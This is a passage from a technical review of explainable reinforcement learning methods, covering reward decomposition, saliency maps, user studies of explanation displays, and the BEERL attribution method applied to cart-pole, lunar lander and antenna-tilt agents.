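where $s'_u$ is the state after the change. For health, the numerator is the larger of the effects of raising and lowering it. The denominator $M_{c,t}$ is the largest effect that the researchers found for that component and that type of change in 16,855 games. Dividing by it puts every map on a scale from 0 to 1.

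Because the denominator is the same in every state, a viewer can compare the brightness of one reward's map at two decision points. Brightness can't be used to compare effects across rewards, because each reward has its own denominator, the largest effect recorded for it. Suppose switching a fort's allegiance changes the value for enemy damage by 10 points, where the largest recorded effect is 20, and the value for friendly forts destroyed by 60 points, where the largest is 120. The fort has a brightness of 0.5 on both maps, although its effect on the second value is six times as large. A viewer can't convert the brightness back to points without knowing both maximums.

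Taking the absolute value also removes the signs, so the effects on the six components no longer add up to the effect on the total, and a map can't show whether an object raised or lowered the expected reward. Unlike the maps, the bars have signs and a common unit.

### What the participants saw

The 124 participants were students at the university. None studied computer science or had taken an AI course, but about half studied engineering, and 78 per cent had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers randomly assigned one of four displays to each session of one to six people, producing four groups of 30 to 32. The control group saw only the game and the score. In addition to these, the saliency group saw saliency maps, the rewards group saw reward bars, and the last group saw both maps and bars.

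After a 20-minute tutorial, everyone worked through the same 14 decision points. At each one they looked at the map, predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw the agent's move and their group's explanation of it, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end they described the agent's method in their own words.

The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of concepts. Participants earned 25 points for recognising each of three facts: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, and it attacks enemies rather than friends. They earned up to 25 more for recognising that it prefers large, healthy targets. They also received small bonuses for subtler observations and lost points for misconceptions.

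### Was the combination needed?

Participants who saw both displays described the agent significantly better than the control group (F = 8.369, p = .005). If the displays had no effect, a difference this large would arise about five times in a thousand. The 62 people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than the 62 who did not (p = .0123). The corresponding difference for saliency maps was weaker and not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .0858). Both papers conclude that people needed both displays to do significantly better than they would with no explanation.

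One could easily take this to mean that bars and maps are more useful together than their separate benefits would suggest. That would be an interaction, and testing for it requires all four groups. If $N$, $S$, $R$ and $B$ are the average scores with neither display, saliency maps, reward bars and both, the interaction is

$$(B-R)-(S-N).$$

It is the benefit of adding maps for people who already have bars, minus the benefit of maps for people who have nothing. Neither paper reports a test of this quantity. The comparison of both with neither cannot replace one, because in four groups of equal size

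$$B-N=\tfrac12\bigl[(R-N)+(B-S)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[(S-N)+(B-R)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the average effect of bars plus the average effect of maps. This sum is the same whether the interaction is positive, negative or zero.

The published statistics imply that $B-N$ was about 22.7 points, of which bars contributed about 13.4 on average and maps 9.3. Scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 31 points, so a difference between two groups had to reach roughly 16 points to be significant. If bars and maps did not interact, bars alone would add 13.4 points and maps alone 9.3, both below the threshold, while the two together would exceed it. Two independent, modest benefits would therefore produce the reported pattern.

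The experiment supports showing both displays over showing neither. It gives no evidence that the displays reinforce each other, but it does not rule this out. With groups of this size, the interaction would have had to be about 22 points to be significant, as large as the entire benefit of showing both.

The scoring also favoured participants who saw the bars. In the tutorial the researchers described the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score, and participants then earned 25 points for writing that the agent maximises its score. Those with bars could nearly read this answer off the screen. Of the 46 people who gave it, 36 had seen bars. They made up 58 per cent of participants with bars, compared with 16 per cent of those without, which gives an average difference of 10.5 points on this item. This one item could therefore account for most of the bars' advantage.

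The saliency group and the group with both displays differed in more than the presence of reward bars. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the saliency group saw a single row of maps, for the action the agent chose, while the other group could see four rows, including maps for separate rewards. No group saw reward bars with only an ordinary saliency map for the total Q-value, so the experiment can't show whether computing a separate map for each reward helped anyone.

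### What people noticed

The participants' comments show more clearly what each display is good for. Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties it had no reason to expect. Its values for damage to friendly units were often strongly negative even when it was attacking an enemy, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. The researchers traced this to drSARSA, whose estimates still reflected the random attacks on friendly units that the agent made only during training.

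All eight had seen reward bars. This is the best evidence in the study that decomposition can expose a fault, because the agent's behaviour looked sensible and a single total would have hidden the problem. Still, 54 of the 62 people with bars did not mention the problem. The saliency maps could not have revealed it on their own, since they show how much a value changes when an object changes, not whether the value is too low.

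The bars also helped participants predict how the agent would respond to enemy tanks, which it ignored unless there was no other enemy on the map. At all three decision points with an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted the agent's choice more often than both groups without them. Many participants without bars assumed that the agent would protect a friendly city from the tank. None of the six reward components refers to tanks, which may be why the agent mostly ignored them.

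Participants who saw maps seemed to pay more attention to the tank's health. Fifteen participants remarked that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen maps. Health may also have mattered most at decision point 10, where the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone in the rewards group predicted this choice incorrectly, and one of them considered only the health of the forts. A participant with both displays correctly predicted that the agent would choose a target that earned enough points and preserved its own health.

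Even the group with both displays did no better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so this case does not prove that a decision can require both kinds of explanation. A few members of the group may have combined the displays successfully, but most did not.

People rarely combined the reward bars and saliency maps. Many participants made their predictions by imagining what the next explanation would look like, for instance which action would have the tallest bar. In the group that saw both displays, 91 per cent of these imagined explanations involved only the reward bars, and just two people imagined bars and maps together.

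### The cost of more information

At decision points 6, 9 and 11, the group with both displays had the lowest prediction accuracy and the control group had the highest. At point 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, and a control participant predicted this correctly, giving that reason. A participant with both displays weighed the tank's own health, then allegiance, then a supposed preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong target.

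The full display was large, with six bars for each of four actions and five maps behind each bar, or 24 bars and 120 maps in total. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision point and 8 for each of the others. The group that saw both bars and maps ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision point, this group took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time that bars alone and maps alone each added. However, that sum allows for reading only one row of maps, and the group may have been reading up to four.

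Participants who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = .007). Anderson and colleagues recommend offering explanations on demand, because at four of the 14 decision points at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly without one.

The accuracy figures need some caution because they count each prediction as either right or wrong. If the agent values two targets almost equally, a person who picks the second-best target scores zero, the same as someone who picks the worst. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, propose partial credit based on the agent's Q-values. One of their measures is the value of the action the agent chose minus the value of the action the person predicted. They illustrate the problem with a board game in which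 86 people predicted the agent's next square. On four questions, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people answered correctly. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, right-or-wrong scoring has little chance of detecting a real difference between explanations.

### Other studies of explanations with people

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Septon, Huber and colleagues, reports two larger online experiments. They combined reward bars with policy summaries, which explain an agent's overall behavior by showing it in a few selected situations. Some participants saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the Q-value. Others saw states drawn at random from the agent's runs. Each selection appeared with or without reward bars, which again gave four groups.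 The participants had to work out an agent's priorities, such as whether a car gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane.

The bars improved accuracy in both experiments, one with 127 people and a highway simulation, the other with 159 people and Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man. Overall, bars with HIGHLIGHTS did no better than bars with random states, though adding HIGHLIGHTS looked more useful when two priorities were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55 per cent of answers were correct with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, compared with 44 per cent with bars and random states, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

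Septon and colleagues suggest that their task may have suited reward bars too well, since the bars nearly display an agent's priorities. The same objection applies to the 25 points for score maximisation in the strategy game. Septon and colleagues' agents also learned with HRA, the rule whose component values in cliff world predicted rewards that the agent never collected. HRA's values do determine the agent's choices, so people can learn its priorities from them. But success at this task doesn't show that the bars predict what will happen, and an engineer may need that prediction more than a list of priorities.

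In an earlier experiment by Huber and others, adding saliency maps to policy summaries brought little benefit. Septon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, a map shows which features matter, but the viewer must infer how they affect the decision. Second, researchers compute the maps after training, so they may not match how the agent decides, whereas the agent learns its component values during training and acts on them. Third, the earlier maps appeared in videos, where details are hard to follow. Septon and colleagues therefore used still images for the reward bars, while the groups without bars watched videos. This difference in format could explain part of the difference between their groups.

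Reward difference explanations describe one action by comparing it with another. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether people find contrastive explanations easier to use than complete ones. Participants used a decision tree to predict an agent's moves in a maze. A complete tree gave the agent's action in every case. A contrastive tree gave the action only where it differed from a simple strategy that participants had memorised, and otherwise referred them to that strategy.

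When the complete tree was no larger than the contrastive one, people either answered faster with it or found it easier. When the contrastive tree was smaller, Narayanan and colleagues found no significant difference, so its smaller size at best made up for the effort of remembering the other strategy. These results come from 51 people, after the researchers excluded 36 who failed the practice questions. They don't transfer directly to an RDX, which compares two actions in one state and requires no memorised strategy, but they suggest showing both actions' component values next to the differences so that the viewer doesn't have to reconstruct those values.

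More recent experiments appear to have tested one type of explanation at a time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 32 works on saliency maps, mostly with Atari games. Researchers do not always test what people can do with these maps. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants answered yes or no when asked whether a map seemed reasonable and matched their own understanding. Such approval is weak evidence because a map can look plausible and still misrepresent the network. Moreover, in Septon and colleagues' highway experiment, the bars improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction.

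*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) gave 70 non-experts a more demanding task, which was to identify the features of the agent's surroundings that had caused it to fail. About half of them received an explanation. The same task would be a good way to compare reward bars with one saliency map for the total reward against reward bars with a map for each component, because someone repairing an agent needs to know both which observation misled it and which reward estimate went wrong as a result.

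## Cart-pole: attributing each reward's value to the inputs

A table of signed attributions shows the direction of an effect and its size in points, neither of which appeared in the strategy game's saliency maps. Terra, Inam and Fersman (2022) produced such tables for agents that learn from several rewards. They called their method *BEERL*, short for "Both Ends Explanations for Reinforcement Learning", where the two ends are the network's inputs and the rewards that make up its output. They applied it to an antenna controller, lunar lander and cart-pole, a standard test problem in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Cart-pole has only four inputs and two rewards, which makes the method easy to follow.

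### Keeping the weights outside the network

*Explaining Operation of a Neural Network* (2025), a patent application that matches BEERL's design and uses the same antenna and lunar lander examples, describes the procedure. The designer first splits the reward into components, scales each one to the same range, such as −1 to 1, and chooses a weight for each. The simulator has to report the components separately because different components can produce the same total. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, rewards of 1 and 0.8 add up to 0.84, but so do rewards of 0.2 and 1.

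The network learns from the unweighted rewards. It has one output for each combination of action and reward component, so cart-pole needs four outputs. A separate last step multiplies each output by its reward weight, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. For cart-pole the total is

$$Q(s,a)=0.2\,Q_{\text{cart}}(s,a)+0.8\,Q_{\text{pole}}(s,a).$$

The explainer, the program that computes the feature attributions, works on the outputs of the second-last layer, before this last step. It therefore attributes the four component Q-values, rather than the two totals, to the input features.

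Multiplying the attributions by the reward weights then gives each input's contribution to the total, if the attribution method is linear and uses the same baseline throughout. One cart-pole state produces 16 attributions (four inputs × two rewards × two actions) and four base values. Attributing only the total for each action would produce eight attributions and two base values.

The patent application also allows the designer to replace a weight with a formula, such as a quadratic one. The designer can't simply apply such a formula to the reward's expected value at the end, because the expected value of a squared reward is not the square of its expected value. For example, if a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the square of its expected value is 1, but the expected value of its square is 2. The cart-pole agent avoids this problem because its weights are fixed.

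### Two levels of explanation

BEERL presents the attributions at two levels. The Q-level explanation contains the attributions before weighting, and the RL-level explanation contains them after weighting. For input feature $i$, reward component $c$ and action $a$, they are

$$E^{Q}_{ic}(s,a)=A_i\bigl(Q_c(\cdot,a)\bigr),\qquad E^{RL}_{ic}(s,a)=w_c\,E^{Q}_{ic}(s,a).$$

Showing contributions at both the Q-level and the RL-level helps explain why an input contributes little to the agent's decision. If an input contributes 10 to a component Q-value at the Q-level and the component has a weight of 0.2, the input contributes only 2 at the RL-level. The low weight causes this reduction, and the designer can change it. If the contribution is already close to zero at the Q-level, the cause is what the network learned. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the input may be irrelevant to that reward.

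At either level, a local explanation covers one action in one state, and a global explanation summarises the attributions over many states. *Explaining Operation of a Neural Network* takes these states from the replay buffer, the memory of past experience on which the network trains. The buffer can still hold states from early in training, when the agent explored a lot and often dropped the pole, so the summary would give weight to situations that the trained agent rarely meets. States from recent runs would better show how the agent behaves now. BEERL also produces contrastive explanations, which show why the agent preferred one action to another.

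### The explainer, the baseline and the learning rule

The patent application allows different explainers. An explainer can perturb one input at a time by setting it to zero or its mean, adding random noise, or substituting a value from recorded data. It can instead use backpropagation, which traces gradients through the network. The application cites DeepLIFT as an existing way to measure the importance of inputs. In the cart-pole results, each combination of action and reward has a base value, as in SHAP explanations. A BEERL table needs an additive method like SHAP, so simple perturbation is unsuitable when inputs interact.

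For cart-pole, unlike the vehicle, setting every input to zero gives a meaningful state, with the cart at the centre, the pole upright, and both motionless. With this state as the baseline, the attributions would show how each departure from perfect balance changes the expected reward. If the baseline were an average over recorded states, the attributions would instead be relative to a typical recorded state. A slight lean could then have a positive attribution because the pole usually leans further.

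The patent application describes how the network trains on batches from the replay buffer, but not which next action each component's update assumes. It cites Juozapaitis and colleagues for reward decomposition, but their comparison included both HRA and drQ. Both can learn from stored experience, so the agent may have used either. If it used HRA, its two component values could assume different future moves, so an engineer should first check those values against the rewards the greedy agent collects.

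### What the cart-pole agent expects

The four inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push the cart left or right. In the original task it earns a reward for every step in which the pole stays up. Terra and colleagues replaced this with a reward for the cart's position, weighted 0.2, and a reward for the pole's angle, weighted 0.8 because balancing is the main task. The agent thus learns to keep the cart near the centre as well as the pole upright. Its base values, rounded here to three decimals, were as follows:

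| | Cart position reward | Pole angle reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left, unweighted | 91.209 | 85.067 | |
| Push right, unweighted | 90.984 | 85.097 | |
| Mean, unweighted | 91.097 | 85.082 | |
| Push left, weighted | 18.242 | 68.053 | 86.295 |
| Push right, weighted | 18.197 | 68.078 | 86.275 |
| Mean, weighted | 18.219 | 68.066 | 86.285 |

Before weighting, the mean value is 91.1 for the cart position reward and 85.1 for the pole reward. After weighting, the means are 18.2 and 68.1. Terra and colleagues regard this reversal as the desired result, because they wanted the agent to put the pole first. But it is weak evidence of what the agent learned. The unweighted means are almost equal, so the weighted ones mostly reflect the chosen weights. The pole's share of the weighted sum is 79 per cent, and its weight is 80 per cent. Any agent that did about equally well on both rewards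 would show the same reversal.

The agent's choice depends on the differences between the two actions, which rank the rewards differently than the means do. Switching from push-left to push-right changes the weighted base value of the cart position reward by −0.045 and that of the pole angle reward by +0.025. The cart position reward therefore affects the comparison at the baseline more than the pole angle reward does, even after weighting, although its total value is much smaller.

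The published table contains an error that affects this comparison. It lists the range of the unweighted cart position values (the difference between the two actions) as 0.124793, but subtracting the values in the same table gives 0.224793. Multiplying 0.224793 by 0.2 gives about 0.045, which matches the printed weighted range, while the smaller figure would give 0.025. The error appears to be a single wrong digit, and it does not affect the weighted results.

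The global explanation shows a similar reversal in the attributions. At the Q-level, every input except the cart's position contributed more to the cart position reward than to the pole angle reward, but at the RL-level the pole angle reward dominated. The pole angle reward has four times the weight of the cart position reward, so an input's main contribution switches to the pole angle reward when its unweighted contribution to the cart position reward is larger by a factor of less than four. The two velocities were the most important inputs, and each contributed significantly to both rewards.

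The pole's angular velocity can affect the cart position reward indirectly, because a falling pole forces the agent to move the cart. Fuel can affect the vehicle's safety value in a similarly indirect way. An attribution table can't separate such indirect effects from direct ones.

In the local example, the agent pushed the cart right, and the cart's position and velocity each raised the value of one reward and lowered the value of the other. Terra and colleagues point out that feature attribution or reward decomposition alone might not have revealed this. One selected state isn't enough to tell how often such conflicts occur. One could check the result by moving the cart slightly in the simulator and measuring whether the two rewards the agent later collects also change in opposite directions.

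### Why push right instead of left?

To explain the preference for pushing right, one subtracts the table for push-left from the table for push-right, including the base values. Write $R$ and $L$ for the two actions, $b_c(a)$ for the base value of component $c$, and

$$\delta_{ic}=w_c\bigl[A_i(Q_c(\cdot,R))-A_i(Q_c(\cdot,L))\bigr]$$

for the weighted difference between the attributions of input $i$. The full contrast is

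$$Q(s,R)-Q(s,L)=\sum_c w_c\bigl[b_c(R)-b_c(L)\bigr]+\sum_c\sum_i\delta_{ic}.$$

For this agent the base-value term is 86.275 − 86.295, or about −0.020, so the agent chooses push-right only if the input attributions sum to more than 0.020 in its favour. If they sum to only 0.01 in its favour, the agent still pushes left.

Terra and colleagues explain the choice of push-right by saying that the contributions of two input–reward pairs outweigh the disadvantage of not pushing left. Their explanation leaves out the base values. The gap of 0.020 may be too small to matter in many states, but the effects of one push are small too, so whether the gap is negligible in a given state depends on how it compares with the attribution differences there.

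Cart-pole is symmetrical, so pushing left in one state is equivalent to pushing right in its mirror image. If the rewards depend only on the cart's distance from the centre and the pole's angle from the vertical, an agent with correct values would value the two actions equally on average over any baseline that contains each state and its mirror image. The gap between these averages therefore means that the baseline states are skewed to one side, that the network has learned an asymmetrical policy or inaccurate values, or some combination of these. Adding the mirror image of every baseline state would help to separate these causes, because any remaining gap would come from the network.

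### From pairs to a shorter explanation

With four inputs and two rewards, a contrast has eight input-reward pairs. Lunar lander has eight inputs and, in Terra and colleagues' version, seven rewards, so a contrast has 56. They shorten these lists with the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), applying it to the pairs $\delta_{ic}$ instead of to whole reward components. A second step, Algorithm 1, compresses the result further.

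The table below illustrates the procedure for a decision to push right. The base values come from the cart-pole agent, but the other figures are invented. All entries are weighted differences, push-right minus push-left.

| Reward | Base values | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Pole angular velocity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | −0.045 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.035 |
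| Pole angle | +0.025 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.055 |
| Sum | −0.020 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.020 |

If we leave out the base values for now, the four negative pairs add up to a disadvantage of 0.08. The largest advantage, 0.06, does not outweigh this alone, but together with another of 0.03 it makes 0.09, which does. The MSX therefore consists of the effects of the pole's angular velocity on the two rewards. Since both pairs involve the same input, we can shorten the explanation to that input alone. Its total of 0.09 also outweighs the other inputs' combined disadvantage of 0.06.

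In the real cart-pole example, Algorithm 1 also reduced two pairs to a single input feature. For a lunar lander decision to fire the right engine instead of doing nothing, the MSX contained four pairs. Horizontal position was paired with both the position and velocity rewards, while vertical velocity and one leg's contact were each paired with the velocity reward. The compressed version named only the two rewards. The pairs involve three inputs but only two rewards, so both examples fit a rule that groups pairs by input or by reward, whichever gives the shorter list. The first draft included the algorithm without explaining it in the text, and one reviewer complained about this.

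Grouping shortens explanations partly because it hides disagreement. When an advantage and a disadvantage belong to the same group, they cancel before the MSX counts them. For grouping by reward,

$$\sum_c\max\Bigl(0,-\sum_i\delta_{ic}\Bigr)\;\le\;\sum_c\sum_i\max(0,-\delta_{ic}),$$

so the total disadvantage can only stay the same or shrink. In the example it shrinks from 0.08 to nothing, because without the base values the row for the cart position reward adds up to +0.01 and the row for the pole angle reward to +0.03. Both rewards then seem to favour pushing right, and there is no trade-off left to explain.

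Including the base values changes that conclusion. The cart position reward now totals −0.035, which favours pushing left, and the agent pushes right only because the pole angle reward outweighs it. Counting the base values as one disadvantage of 0.020 also raises the total disadvantage to 0.10, so the two original pairs no longer suffice and the MSX needs a third, the effect of the pole's angle on the pole angle reward. Counting the two base-value differences separately would produce a list of four entries, including the pole angle reward's base-value advantage.

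An MSX therefore depends on how the total is divided, even when the Q-values and the decision stay the same. Anyone compressing an MSX should recompute the sums after grouping and state whether they include the base values. Replacing the names of the pairs with the names of their rewards could be misleading, because in the example both pairs in the original MSX favour pushing right, but one belongs to the cart position reward, which on balance counts against pushing right.

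### Do separate weights make training more stable?

Terra and colleagues claim that learning from unweighted rewards also avoids vanishing and exploding gradients. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's parameters, so it stalls if the gradients become tiny and can become unstable if they grow very large. One reviewer asked for an explanation and experimental proof, and in the second round called the replies to the review comprehensive and convincing. *Explaining Operation of a Neural Network* repeats the claim without an experiment.

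There is a sound argument behind it. If the network minimises half the squared difference between its output $Q$ and a target $y$, the gradient for a parameter $\theta$ is

$$(Q-y)\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\theta}.$$

Multiplying a reward by $w$ multiplies both its Q-value and its target by $w$, so the first factor is $w$ times as large for the same relative error. The weights of Terra and colleagues' lunar lander agent run from 0.03 to 100, a ratio of more than 3,000. If the network learned the weighted rewards, errors in the most heavily weighted components would outweigh the others in any layers the components share. Terra and colleagues warn that outputs could then reach 2,000, and their own weighted base values for the position reward are even higher, at about 10,000.

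This is a problem of scale, however, whereas "vanishing and exploding gradients" usually refers to gradients that shrink or grow as they pass back through many layers. Normalising the rewards doesn't remove that cause. It also doesn't guarantee small outputs, because a Q-value adds up rewards over many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. In cart-pole, keeping the weights separate made the outputs larger. The network had to learn values of about 91 and 85, while the weighted values would have been 18 and 68.

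Another drawback of separate weights is that training on normalised rewards penalises a relative error in an unimportant component as much as one in an important component. The last step multiplies these errors by the weights, so an error of 0.1 in a component with a weight of 100 changes the total by 10. A fair test would train the same lunar lander network with the weights included in the rewards and with the weights applied afterwards, repeat each version from several random starting points, and compare the gradients and the landings. Cart-pole is a poor test because its weights differ only by a factor of four.

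### Was the connection missing?

The saliency maps in the 2019 strategy-game system connected objects in the input to each component Q-value. They are a clear counterexample to the patent application's claim that existing methods did not explain how input features relate to reward components. They also contradict Terra's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Telecommunications*, which says the connection between feature attribution and reward decomposition was missing in the literature. The reference list of *BEERL* includes *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, which describes the 2019 system.

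It is easier to defend the narrower claim that BEERL's attributions can be added up, weighted by reward and subtracted between actions, as its contrasts over input–reward pairs require. The strategy game's maps can't be combined in these ways because they lack signs and a common scale. However, the 2019 researchers ran an experiment with participants, whereas Terra and colleagues evaluated BEERL by applying it to trained agents and interpreting the charts themselves. Their evaluation can show that the method gives more detailed explanations, but not that these would help other people understand an agent better.

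## Lunar lander and antenna tilt: finding and correcting a biased reward

An attribution table is of limited use to a developer who doesn't know what it should contain. For example, if the pole's angular velocity contributes heavily to the cart position reward, the developer can't tell whether that is a fault or sensible anticipation. Terra and colleagues have the developer write down which inputs should matter for which reward, and then score the agent against these expectations. They did this for cart-pole and lunar lander. For the antenna controller, they also changed the reward weights in response to the biases they found.

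### Relevance tables and focus values

The developer's expectations go into a relevance table, which holds a score $N_{ic}$ between 0 and 1 for each input feature $i$ and reward component $c$. A score of 1 means that the feature is fully relevant to that reward. For cart-pole, Terra and colleagues chose these scores:

| Reward | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Pole angular velocity |
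|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pole angle | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If $M_{ic}$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to component $c$ in the global explanation, the focus value of that component is

$$F_c=\frac{\sum_i M_{ic}N_{ic}}{\sum_i M_{ic}}.$$

This is an average of the relevance scores in which the features that contribute more count for more. Multiplying a component by its reward weight multiplies every $M_{ic}$ in the fraction by the same number, so the focus value is the same before and after weighting. The weights enter only when one averages over the components:

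$$W=\frac{\sum_c w_cF_c}{\sum_c w_c}.$$

*Explaining Operation of a Neural Network* gives the formula for $F_c$ without absolute-value signs, but the formula makes sense only if it uses the absolute values of the contributions. Suppose one feature contributes +3 and has a relevance of 1, while another contributes −2 and has a relevance of 0.5. With signed contributions, the focus value is (3 − 1)/(3 − 2) = 2, although neither relevance is above 1. With absolute values, it is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

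The cart-pole agent had a focus value of 0.7587 for the cart position reward and 0.9449 for the pole angle reward. The weighted mean is therefore 0.2 × 0.7587 + 0.8 × 0.9449 = 0.9077, compared with an unweighted mean of 0.852.

These figures look high partly because the relevance table contains no score below 0.5, so no focus value can fall below 0.5. The attribution shares behind them are more informative. Let $p$ be the share of the cart position reward's attribution that goes to the two inputs with a score of 1. Then $F=p+0.5(1-p)$, so $p=2F-1$, or about 52 per cent. The other 48 per cent goes to the pole's angle and angular velocity. An agent that drew equally on all four inputs would score 0.75 on this reward, so 0.7587 is hardly evidence of focus. The evidence is stronger for the pole angle reward. Only 11 per cent of its attribution goes to the cart's position, compared with 25 per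 cent under an even spread, which would produce a focus value of 0.875.

### Seven rewards in lunar lander

Terra and colleagues added lunar lander to their paper after a reviewer asked for more practical examples. They split the reward into seven components: position, velocity, angle, one for each leg, and penalties for using the main engine and the side engines. They included no bonus for landing or penalty for crashing. Dividing the weighted base values by the unweighted ones gives weights of 100 for position, velocity and angle, 10 for each leg, 0.3 for the main engine and 0.03 for the side engines, which match those in the standard simulator.

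The engine costs show why a developer needs explanations from both before and after weighting. Before weighting, their base values are about −37 and −51, and the lander's height contributes significantly to the expected cost of the main engine. After weighting, the base values are about −11 and −1.5, compared with roughly 10,000 for position, and the input contributions to the engine costs are barely visible. Someone who saw only the weighted chart could wrongly conclude that the network had learned nothing about fuel.

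The table below compares the published focus values with what they would be if every input contributed equally. The last column depends only on the relevance scores.

| Reward | Weight | Focus value | Focus value with an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100 | 0.848 | 0.625 |
| Velocity | 100 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Angle | 100 | 0.698 | 0.625 |
| Leg 1 | 10 | 0.827 | 0.563 |
| Leg 2 | 10 | 0.787 | 0.563 |
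| Main engine | 0.3 | 0.805 | 0.563 |
| Side engines | 0.03 | 0.785 | 0.875 |
| Weighted mean | | 0.749 | 0.641 |
| Unweighted mean | | 0.777 | 0.643 |

The weighted mean is lower than the unweighted one because velocity and angle have the lowest focus values and two of the highest weights. Terra and colleagues conclude that these high-priority rewards do not focus on the desired inputs. Position, velocity and angle together carry 94 per cent of the total weight, so a developer can learn almost nothing about the engines from the weighted mean. Even a focus value of zero for the main engine would lower it by less than 0.001.

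Comparing the columns changes the ranking of the components. Velocity scores no better than an even spread of attribution would, which supports Terra and colleagues' concern. The side engines score 0.785, higher than velocity or angle, but they are the only component that scores below an even spread. The developer generously gave six of the eight inputs a relevance of 1 for the side engines, which keeps their score high even though 43 per cent of the attribution goes to the other two inputs, the lander's height and vertical speed.

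Other choices in the relevance table matter just as much. If Terra and colleagues had scored the less relevant inputs 0 instead of 0.5, the focus value would have been 0.38 for velocity and 0.70 for position, with the same agent and attributions. The table also has to allow for indirect effects on future rewards. Terra and colleagues give angular speed a relevance of zero for the main engine, because firing that engine can't correct a spin. But a spinning lander may first need to straighten up and then brake harder, so its angular speed could well help to predict how much the main engine will fire later, and a good prediction would then lower the focus value.

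A low focus value is therefore a reason to check the attribution table, but it does not prove that the network is wrong. An agent that relies on the approved inputs could also have a high focus value and still crash the lander.

### Acting on the lunar lander results

The patent application lists changes a developer might make to a lunar lander agent. In its example, the horizontal position and angular speed contribute little, so the developer could remove them from the input or partly retrain the network to use them. The engine rewards contribute least, so the developer could also drop them. The application describes the network as performing well, on the grounds that six of the eight inputs contribute significantly and five of the seven rewards focus on the correct features.

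Removing an input because its average contribution is small is risky, since the input may matter in only a few states and averaging over thousands of others will hide this. For example, in Terra and colleagues' contrast for firing the right engine, two of the four input–reward pairs that settled the decision involved the horizontal position. Without this input, the lander could not tell which side of the pad it was on. It is safer to retrain without the feature and check where the lander comes down, including after starts that push it far to one side.

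A reward component with a large value also doesn't necessarily decide the action. Terra and colleagues consider it appropriate that position has the highest base value, since the lander's main goal is to reach the pad. Yet for the baseline states, firing the main engine has the highest average total value of the four actions and the lowest position value. Compared with doing nothing, the weighted differences are about −10.0 for position, +21.3 for velocity, +8.4 for angle and −2.1 for the two legs together, so velocity and angle outweigh position. The engine costs amount to only −0.1, so at the baseline they matter little, whether judged by their value or by the difference between actions.

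The position value is about 100 before weighting, which is worth checking. With rewards scaled to at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would have to earn the maximum reward at every step forever to reach that value. But it earns the position reward by getting closer to the pad, which it can't do indefinitely. Either the scaling turns small improvements into large rewards or the network overestimates the rewards. Adding up the position rewards the agent collects would show which. The focus value can't show this because it is a ratio that doesn't depend on the scale.

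### Tilting an antenna

The main application of BEERL is remote electrical tilt, which adjusts the vertical angle of a mobile-network antenna's beam. Tilting the beam down strengthens the signal near the mast and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but users at the edge of the cell may lose coverage. The agent can tilt the beam up, tilt it down or leave it unchanged.

In the patent application's version, the agent observes six statistics about the users' connections. Three are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the signal-to-interference-and-noise ratio (SINR), which compares the wanted signal with everything that disturbs it. The other three are the 10th, 50th and 75th percentiles of throughput, the rate at which data gets through. The reward has four components: average SINR, average throughput, a weighted bitrate, and a measure of traffic quality called GoodTraffic.

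The attributions show that GoodTraffic dominated the total because of its weight of 30, not because the network had learned it better. Before weighting, the 90th percentile of SINR contributed slightly more to the weighted bitrate than to GoodTraffic, and the 75th percentile of throughput contributed about equally to both. After weighting, both inputs mattered mainly through GoodTraffic, while average SINR and the weighted bitrate hardly affected the total. Reward decomposition alone could not have shown that the weights were the cause, and more training would not have helped.

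Whether this dominance counts as a bias depends on what the operator wants. Terra and colleagues contrast the antenna with cart-pole, where they deliberately gave one reward priority, which suggests they wanted the antenna's rewards to be more even.

The two most important inputs describe users with good connections, while the 10th percentile of throughput, which describes users with poor ones, contributed least to every reward. *Explaining Operation of a Neural Network* suggests that the developer could remove this input to make the network more efficient. An operator who cares about badly served users might instead add a reward for serving them. The percentiles also tend to rise and fall together, so the network could use one and give little weight to another without losing much information. Small contributions therefore do not establish that the agent neglects badly served users. To find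 out, one would have to measure their service as the agent changes the tilt.

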